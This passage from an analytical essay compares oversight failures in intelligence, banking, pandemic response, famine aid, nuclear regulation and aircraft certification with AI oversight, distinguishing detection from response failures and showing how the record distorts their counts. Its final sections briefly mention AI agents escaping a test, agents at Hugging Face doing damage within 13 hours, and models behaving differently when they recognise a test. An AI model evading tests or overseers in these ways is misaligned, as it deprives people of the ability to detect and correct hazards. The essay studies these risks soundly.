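His notes include an example from Israel. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had raised a false alarm in May, so he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers when he was right in October.

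Preventing a conflict requires early warning, but a warning achieves nothing if governments won't act on it. George and Holl (1997) gave this problem its usual name in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, says that current systems for predicting conflict rarely prompt timely political action, even when they work well.

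According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, American agencies correctly predicted that Russia would probably invade Ukraine in 2022, and when, and made that prediction public, but the policy response was too weak for so clear a warning. The article draws on its author's experience of the months before the invasion. Nobody can know whether a stronger response would have stopped Russia.

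This literature supports a narrower claim than it first seems to, because many of these cases are escalation failures rather than response failures. A leader who hears a warning and doesn't believe it has not recognised the hazard. Betts also objects to separating the stages at all, because analysis and decision influence each other. For example, analysts may stop looking for signs of a war if the president has made it clear that he doesn't want to hear about one.

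### Three bank regulators with one philosophy

American banks have several regulators, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied their failures since the 1980s. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviewed 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum standards for capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. It concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 cases.

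Three federal regulators oversaw the banks. All three had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with troubled banks. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2015) found that unsafe practices remained uncorrected in 26 of the 37 cases. Forceful action was usually associated with better results, so the regulators had tools that worked.

That is good evidence of a shared cause but weaker evidence of joint failure, because each bank had one main federal regulator and the three agencies were mostly failing at different banks. Their common philosophy suggests a second regulator would have added little at any one bank, but the 1991 review didn't test this.

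The bank failures of March 2023 come closer to a test, because each bank had a federal and a state regulator. The Federal Reserve and a California agency supervised Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and a New York agency supervised Signature Bank. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) puts the estimated cost of the two failures to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion.

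Since 2018, federal examiners had reported concerns about liquidity at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, meaning their ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Auditors checked 16 concerns that the Federal Reserve had sent to Silicon Valley Bank and found that it had clearly explained in each one what the bank had to fix. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC took enforcement action against Signature one day before it failed.

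The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. *Key Takeaways* from the same review also describes misjudgement. Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong from 2017 to 2021, although its assets nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021. Three successive annual examinations found weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but supervisors issued no formal finding until November 2022. When they saw problems, they kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. The case therefore contains both escalation and response failures.

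The review attributes part of the delay to a shift in policy that raised the burden of proof on supervisors. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken over bank supervision only in July 2022, so this explanation put some of the blame on his predecessor. GAO (2024) later found that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for corporate governance and risk management. This may also have delayed stronger action, in which case the delay was partly due to a lack of authority.

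The explanations at Signature were different. According to JD Supra, the FDIC said its New York office couldn't fully staff the examination team, so it finished some reviews late or not at all. FedFin's *GAO Slams Fed, FDIC* reports that New York's state regulator also blamed staff shortages, along with a cumbersome process for reviewing reports. Signature is the clearest joint failure in the banking record because both agencies gave the same reason for being slow, though an agency has an obvious interest in blaming its budget.

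### A trigger that came too late

The bank regulators also all relied on the same legal trigger. Since 1991, American law has required them to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature's was 10%. These ratios were high enough that the law did not require regulators to act. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day.

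GAO anticipated this weakness in 1991, when it proposed four "tripwires" that would each force regulators to respond. The first would have applied to unsafe practices at a bank that still looked healthy, the second to bad loans and poor earnings, and only the last two to falling capital. Congress made the capital triggers binding, but in 1994 it gave regulators broad discretion over the others. The Federal Reserve told GAO that it had never used those powers to escalate a concern, and the FDIC had used them three times since January 2018. GAO asked for earlier triggers again in 2011 and 2024.

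Federal Reserve officials objected that fixed criteria would limit examiners' judgement when a new kind of risk appeared. FDIC officials expected earlier triggers to be cheap and useful, but warned that the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one. An older FDIC study of the 1980s found that examiners struggled to tell dangerous behaviour from ordinary innovation while a bank was still solvent and profitable.

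The FDIC has since adopted a compromise. If a serious concern is still open after one examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement and justify in writing any decision against it. At Signature, this rule would have made them consider enforcement as early as 2019.

### Governments in February 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared its highest level of alarm over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020. Every government received the warning and had some power to act within its own borders. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode for the WHO, called the following month "a lost month".

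Only a minority of governments started coordinated protective measures. According to the development magazine D+C, the Panel found that most neither understood the threat well enough nor knew what to do about it. Many of them therefore had an escalation failure, and some that did understand the threat had no plan. According to the journalist Jason Gale, Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Panel, told reporters that some countries did more only once their intensive-care beds began to fill.

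Scores of governments waited at the same time, which looks like strong correlation. They were all poorly prepared, and each could see that most of its neighbours were waiting too. But some governments acted early, and the Panel praised China and several countries in the Asia-Pacific region for doing so. Some of those countries had fought serious outbreaks of SARS or MERS, two related diseases, so they had plans and recent memories that most of Europe lacked.

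The governments that acted didn't stop the pandemic, because none of them could contain the virus for the others. In the two-stage formula for AI oversight, any one responder can stop the hazard alone. With a spreading virus, one government's failure to contain it can expose the rest. AI hazards could be of either kind. One developer can stop its own runaway test, but if several developers have models with the same dangerous ability and one pauses, the others' models keep running.

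### The Somali famine of 2011

In the second half of 2010, two monitoring bodies, one funded by the United States and the other run by the United Nations, began warning of a food crisis in Somalia. The United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011. A study the two bodies later commissioned estimated that about 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have otherwise.

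The major donors all received the warnings, and any of them could have paid for more aid. Most of the extra money came only after the famine declaration. Several causes of the delay affected many donors and charities at once. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled aid agencies, and agencies feared prosecution under American counterterrorism law if supplies reached the group. A 2013 report by the research institute Chatham House also stressed politics, since a minister who pays early for a famine that never comes gets little thanks and may look wasteful.

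These causes are a mixture of missing authority, missing access and missing will, so a failure of will only partly explains the famine. When drought threatened Somalia with famine again in 2017, donors paid much earlier, and aid agencies generally credit the early money with helping to prevent one. The memory of 2011 seems to have influenced several donors at the same time, which suggests that a shared cause can improve responses as well as delay them.

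### Davis-Besse and the limits of one regulator's failure

In autumn 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had cracks in the nozzles where its control rods pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. They drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned spring refuelling, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown in mid-February 2002.

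In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's pressure at that spot. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay, but the chairman disputed this.

It is fair to say, as many accounts do, that the regulator ignored a warning about the cracks. But the cavity was a detection failure, because the regulator didn't know it existed. FirstEnergy later admitted that its staff had given the Commission false information about inspections of the lid.

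Davis-Besse is an example of a single point of failure, because only one regulator could have ordered the shutdown. The case therefore provides no evidence about correlation between regulators. A second body with the same power might have insisted on the December shutdown, or it might have had the same worry about the company's costs.

### When most overseers missed the hazard

Bank examiners were better at noticing trouble at individual banks than in the financial system as a whole. GAO's 2015 review found that before the 2007–2009 crisis, examiners had often spotted risky practices at banks that later failed. But it concluded that they couldn't judge the danger to the whole system by looking at banks one at a time, because much of that danger came from markets and firms that banking rules barely covered.

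The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was responsible for monitoring whole economies. In 2011, its Independent Evaluation Office reported that the Fund had given few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators blamed groupthink and a widespread belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Staff also hesitated to challenge national authorities, who had better data on their own banks. The Fund and the regulators it advised therefore shared the belief that a crisis was unlikely and relied on the same source of data.

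A few economists saw the danger before the 2008 financial crisis. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned in 2005 that financial innovation might have made a catastrophe more likely, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had similar worries about rising credit. None of them could order a bank to do anything. If Rajan's speech counts as a warning to the whole system, the crisis could be called a response failure. But most of the people with power did not recognise the hazard, so it is better described as a failure of detection and escalation.

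The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer detection failure by outside overseers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments and that the FAA therefore never assessed it as a whole. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Regulators in other countries relied heavily on the FAA's work, so the same incomplete documents misled them too.

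Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the failure to detect the problem became a failure to respond to it. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed, yet the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, China grounded the model within about a day, and European regulators followed. The United States grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's evidence, so they added little to the detection of the problem, but they could still ground the model without the FAA's permission.

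| Case | Who noticed | Who could act | Shared cause | Who broke the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak banks, 1980s | Usually one main regulator per bank | The same regulator | A cooperative philosophy, mostly at separate banks | Regulators in the cases where they used strong measures |
| Signature Bank | FDIC and New York | Both | Staff shortages, by their own account | Neither in time |
| February 2020 | All governments heard the alarm, but many misjudged it | Each government at home | Weak preparation and waiting for others | China and several Asia-Pacific countries |
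| Somalia, 2011 | Major donors and aid agencies | Donors, and agencies with access | Lost access, legal fears and political risk | Hardly any large donor before July 2011 |
| Davis-Besse | One regulator, which knew of the cracks but not the cavity | The regulator and the owner | None to measure | Nobody |
| Before the 2008 crisis | A few economists | National regulators | A belief that a crisis was unlikely | Rajan and others, without power to act |
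| 737 MAX certification | Some Boeing staff | The FAA and foreign regulators | Boeing's incomplete information | Nobody before the crashes |

Overseers who missed a hazard had mostly relied on the same evidence or assumption, while those who noticed one but waited had mostly faced the same disincentives to act or lacked the same preparation. Seven well-known cases can't establish whether detection or response failures are more common.

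### Which failures leave a record

The record can badly distort a count of failures, because noticed hazards leave documents while missed ones usually enter the record only after they do harm. In an invented example with 100 hazards, all the overseers miss 40 of them, somebody notices another 20 but nobody responds, and the overseers stop the remaining 40. If a quarter of the missed hazards and nine-tenths of the noticed ones eventually enter the record, it will contain 10 detection failures and 18 response failures. A historian would then find nearly twice as many response failures as detection failures, when there were actually half as many.

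The distortion depends only on the two recording rates. In this example, noticed hazards are 3.6 times as likely as missed ones to enter the record (0.9 ÷ 0.25), so the true ratio of response failures to detection failures, 0.5, becomes 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8. A historian who knew both rates could recover the true ratio by dividing the recorded one by 3.6, but the rate for missed hazards is almost impossible to know because nobody has a list of them.

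Successes are probably even harder to find. Betts cites Avi Shlaim's paradox that a correct prediction of an attack looks like a mistake if the enemy calls the attack off because it has lost the advantage of surprise. Suppose the record includes only 4 of the 40 hazards that overseers stopped, but 18 of the 20 that somebody noticed and nobody responded to. Warnings then appear to fail 82% of the time (18 of 22), when they really failed 33% of the time (20 of 60). The warning-response literature could be right about every war it describes and still make governments look far less responsive than they are.

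Selection also makes failures look more correlated than they are. Suppose two responders each fail to act on 30% of recognised hazards, independently of each other. Out of 100 hazards, both fail on 9 and exactly one fails on 42. The 42 do no harm, because the other responder steps in, so they rarely lead to an inquiry. If inquiries cover only the other 9, every recorded failure by one responder coincides with a failure by the other, even though the two fail independently.

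To measure how correlated failures are, researchers need the cases in which one body failed and another made up for it. Nuclear plant operators collect such cases by testing components when they aren't in demand. Bank regulators, health ministries and aid donors have no equivalent routine, so disasters in their fields can reveal a shared cause but not how often it operates.

### Warnings that look clearer afterwards

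Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easy to foresee. In an experiment the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended thought that ending had been more likely all along than did those who weren't told.

Investigators start with the outcome and look back for signs of it. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and a certain warning sign comes before 4 of those 5. Investigators would find the sign in 80% of disasters and might call it obvious. But if a tenth of the 995 harmless projects also show it, about 104 projects have the sign and only 4 of them (roughly 4%) end in disaster. Silicon Valley Bank's long list of open concerns looks damning now, but to judge what it meant in 2021, we would need to know how many banks had similar lists and survived.

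The governments that waited in February 2020 deserve some of the same allowance. The WHO had declared five international health emergencies before, and in most countries none had required drastic measures. Betts repeats a story about a British official who rejected every prediction of war from 1903 to 1950 and said he had been wrong only twice, when the two world wars began.

Hindsight bias tends to make investigators record detection failures as ignored warnings. If they relabel 3 of the 10 recorded detection failures in the invented example as response failures, the record becomes 7 detection failures and 21 response failures, a three-to-one ratio in the wrong direction. Investigators can limit this error by counting only what people demonstrably understood at the time, as the classification of the AI cases did.

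Some records make a response failure look like a detection failure. Officials who knew about a hazard have a strong reason to say that nobody could have known, since missing a hazard usually sounds more forgivable than ignoring it. If they never wrote down their doubts, an inquiry may believe them. But written warnings are so common in these fields that recording bias probably still exaggerates response failures overall.

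### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several of these weaknesses aren't specific to one industry. The bank rules that applied only once capital had fallen resemble California's and New York's definitions of an AI incident, most of which require that harm has already occurred. Boeing's fragmented documents and FirstEnergy's false information show how a company can keep problems hidden from overseers who rely on it for information, and AI regulators depend on developers at least as much. The bodies that did better usually had an advantage the others lacked, such as recent experience of SARS or the legal power to ground an aircraft without asking Washington.

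The differences between these fields and AI oversight matter as much as the similarities. Bank examiners knew what a failing bank looked like, because regulators had examined banks for generations and more than 2,300 American banks and thrifts (savings institutions that mainly made home loans) failed or needed rescue in the 1980s. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents escaping a test, so AI overseers probably miss a larger share of hazards than bank examiners do. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas falling capital and failing harvests don't adapt to the people watching them.

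Bank supervisors and AI overseers also differ in their authority and in the time they have to act. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC could have ordered changes at their banks years earlier, so their delays mostly came from misjudgement, reluctance and thin staffing. Most AI overseers lack such powers and can't order a halt, however determined their staff are. Concerns about Signature stayed open for about five years, while the agents at Hugging Face did much of their damage in 13 hours. An AI regulator could copy the FDIC's rule about concerns that stay open for a whole examination cycle, but it would have to measure the cycle in hours for an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

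Banking offers the most direct lesson for the resident evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. For decades, examiners in a similar role have monitored large American banks year-round. At Silicon Valley Bank, the examiners had access, found many of the right problems and explained them clearly in writing. But they had no rule for how many unresolved problems were too many, and the bank grew too quickly for them to agree on a limit.
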